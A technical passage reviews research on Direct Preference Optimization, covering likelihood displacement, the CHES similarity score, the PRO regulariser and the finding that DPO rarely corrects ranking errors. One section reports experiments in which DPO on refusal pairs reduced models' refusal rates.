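"Unintentional Unalignment" reports catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which probability shifts to responses with the opposite meaning, after DPO training on a single prompt with one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to harmless variants such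 as lowercase "yes". The effect also appeared with IPO and in models without prior supervised fine-tuning.

This happens because a network chooses its next token by comparing the hidden representation of the text so far with a vector for each token. Training the network to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Every other token whose vector points in that direction becomes more likely too.

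Suppose, as a simplification, that each vector is one number measuring how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so an update to the hidden representation changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2, up to a common factor. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

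For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖²

H is the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the response. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability for such pairs. This prediction was tested by training models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced larger falls, while those with the lowest scores made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, didn't predict the falls.

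They also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt, and treated refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

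Raheja and Pochhi blame displacement on the limitations of offline data, but here the responses came from the models themselves. The similarity of the paired responses explains displacement better. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting levels. Training on human-labelled responses from a wider range of models also avoided the problem.

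RLHF can make this kind of error too. In the one-number illustration, an explicit reward model that used the same numbers as its features and was trained only to prefer "No" to "Never" would also score "Yes" highest. RLHF would then teach the policy to say "Yes". But offline DPO lacks a chance to find the error. If a policy starts complying with unsafe prompts during online training, the training produces pairs of refusals and compliant responses, and a sound reward model can correct the mistake. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO and iterative DPO produced far safer models than offline DPO.

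### Restoring a missing constraint

Guo and colleagues trace the freedom in DPO's loss to one of its parts. For a single pair with margin m, the loss splits into two terms:

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + ½ [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ]

The term −m/2 rewards a larger margin and depends on the label. The bracketed term acts as a regulariser, because it penalises a large margin in either direction and would be the same if the labels were reversed. With labelled pairs alone, the regulariser compares only the two responses in each pair, so it doesn't change if the probabilities of both fall by the same factor.

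Because the regulariser needs no labels, a developer could in principle apply it to every possible pair of responses. Guo and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of this fuller loss, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Responses that win more often than average have a higher ratio, and those that lose more often have a lower one. For a prompt with one labelled pair, the chosen response therefore has the highest ratio. Since the ratios always average 1 under the reference model, the chosen response's ratio must be above 1, so it ends up more likely than at the start.

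Comparing all possible responses is impossible in practice, so their method, PRO, treats the unlabelled ones as a single item. That item has almost all the probability before and after training, so its implicit reward is close to 0. The version for pairs therefore amounts to the DPO loss plus a penalty on each response's own implicit reward. In the table above, DPO gives both trained policies a loss of 0.37, while PRO gives 1.99 to the policy that lowers the probability of both responses and 1.80 to the one that raises the probability of the chosen response.

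In the HH-RLHF experiment, length and win rate stayed steady under PRO but deteriorated under DPO. Guo and colleagues also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and chose the best β for each method.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 51.5% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 19.8% | 19.2% | 61.8% |
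| PRO, trained on pairs | 20.2% | 19.6% | 29.0% | 61.3% |

The clearest gain was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The uncorrected win rate and the score on ARC, a set of science questions, barely changed. Fixing the fall in probability therefore helped on some tasks, but on others DPO had already produced most of the improvement.

Another experiment shows that a larger β doesn't always restrain the policy enough. When responses were labelled individually and 99% of the desirable ones were removed, PRO produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 didn't fix this, but raising a separate weight on the regulariser from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%. This is because β controls how quickly the regulariser's pull reaches its maximum as the policy moves away from the reference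 model, while the separate weight sets that maximum.

Other remedies address the same weakness. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding a supervised term on the chosen responses stopped the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. Guo and colleagues object that supervised terms can interfere with learning the preferences, since the chosen response may only be the better of two poor ones. MIO limits the fall with its own loss, and HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. Several quite different changes help, which suggests that the problem lies in what DPO's data and loss leave unconstrained rather than in the shared objective.

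### Better responses without a better ranking

People often describe DPO as teaching a model to rank the chosen response above the rejected one. Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring ranking accuracy, which is how often a trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. The accuracy of the implicit reward is a different measure, which compares how much each response's probability has changed from the reference model.

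Most of the preference-trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On one set of validation pairs, two models trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, both scored 42%, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, scored 40%. The chosen responses were longer, which lowered these scores, but adjusting for length raised them only to 53% or 54%. Poor ranking is therefore a failure both methods share.

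They then followed three models through DPO training. When held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from larger margins on pairs already in the right order.

The formula for the loss explains why. Let c be how much higher the rejected response's log-probability is under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if:

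DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.31. With c = 50, it must fall to 0.007, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence in the label. Yang and colleagues' measurements of a reference model suggest that gaps of that size are common.

Estimates differ on how far these scores fall short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfectly trained model would usually rank over 90% of the pairs correctly. But for pairs on which all the labelers agreed, Chen and colleagues assumed that people almost always prefer the chosen response, which makes the optimal margin very large. Yang and colleagues more recently assumed weaker preferences, and their estimate implies that even the optimum would rank only about 55% of pairs correctly. The shared objective may therefore require part of the apparent failure.

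A model can also get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving and test loss kept falling. Comparing models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between win rate and the accuracy of the implicit reward.

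These results rule out the simplest version of the ranking account. DPO can improve a model's responses without correcting the order of most wrongly ranked pairs, and further progress on the ranking can make the responses worse. A weaker version is still plausible. Training on the pairs may teach the policy to favour certain features, such as following instructions, and small changes in those features may improve the responses it writes even when they are too small to reverse the order of a particular pair.
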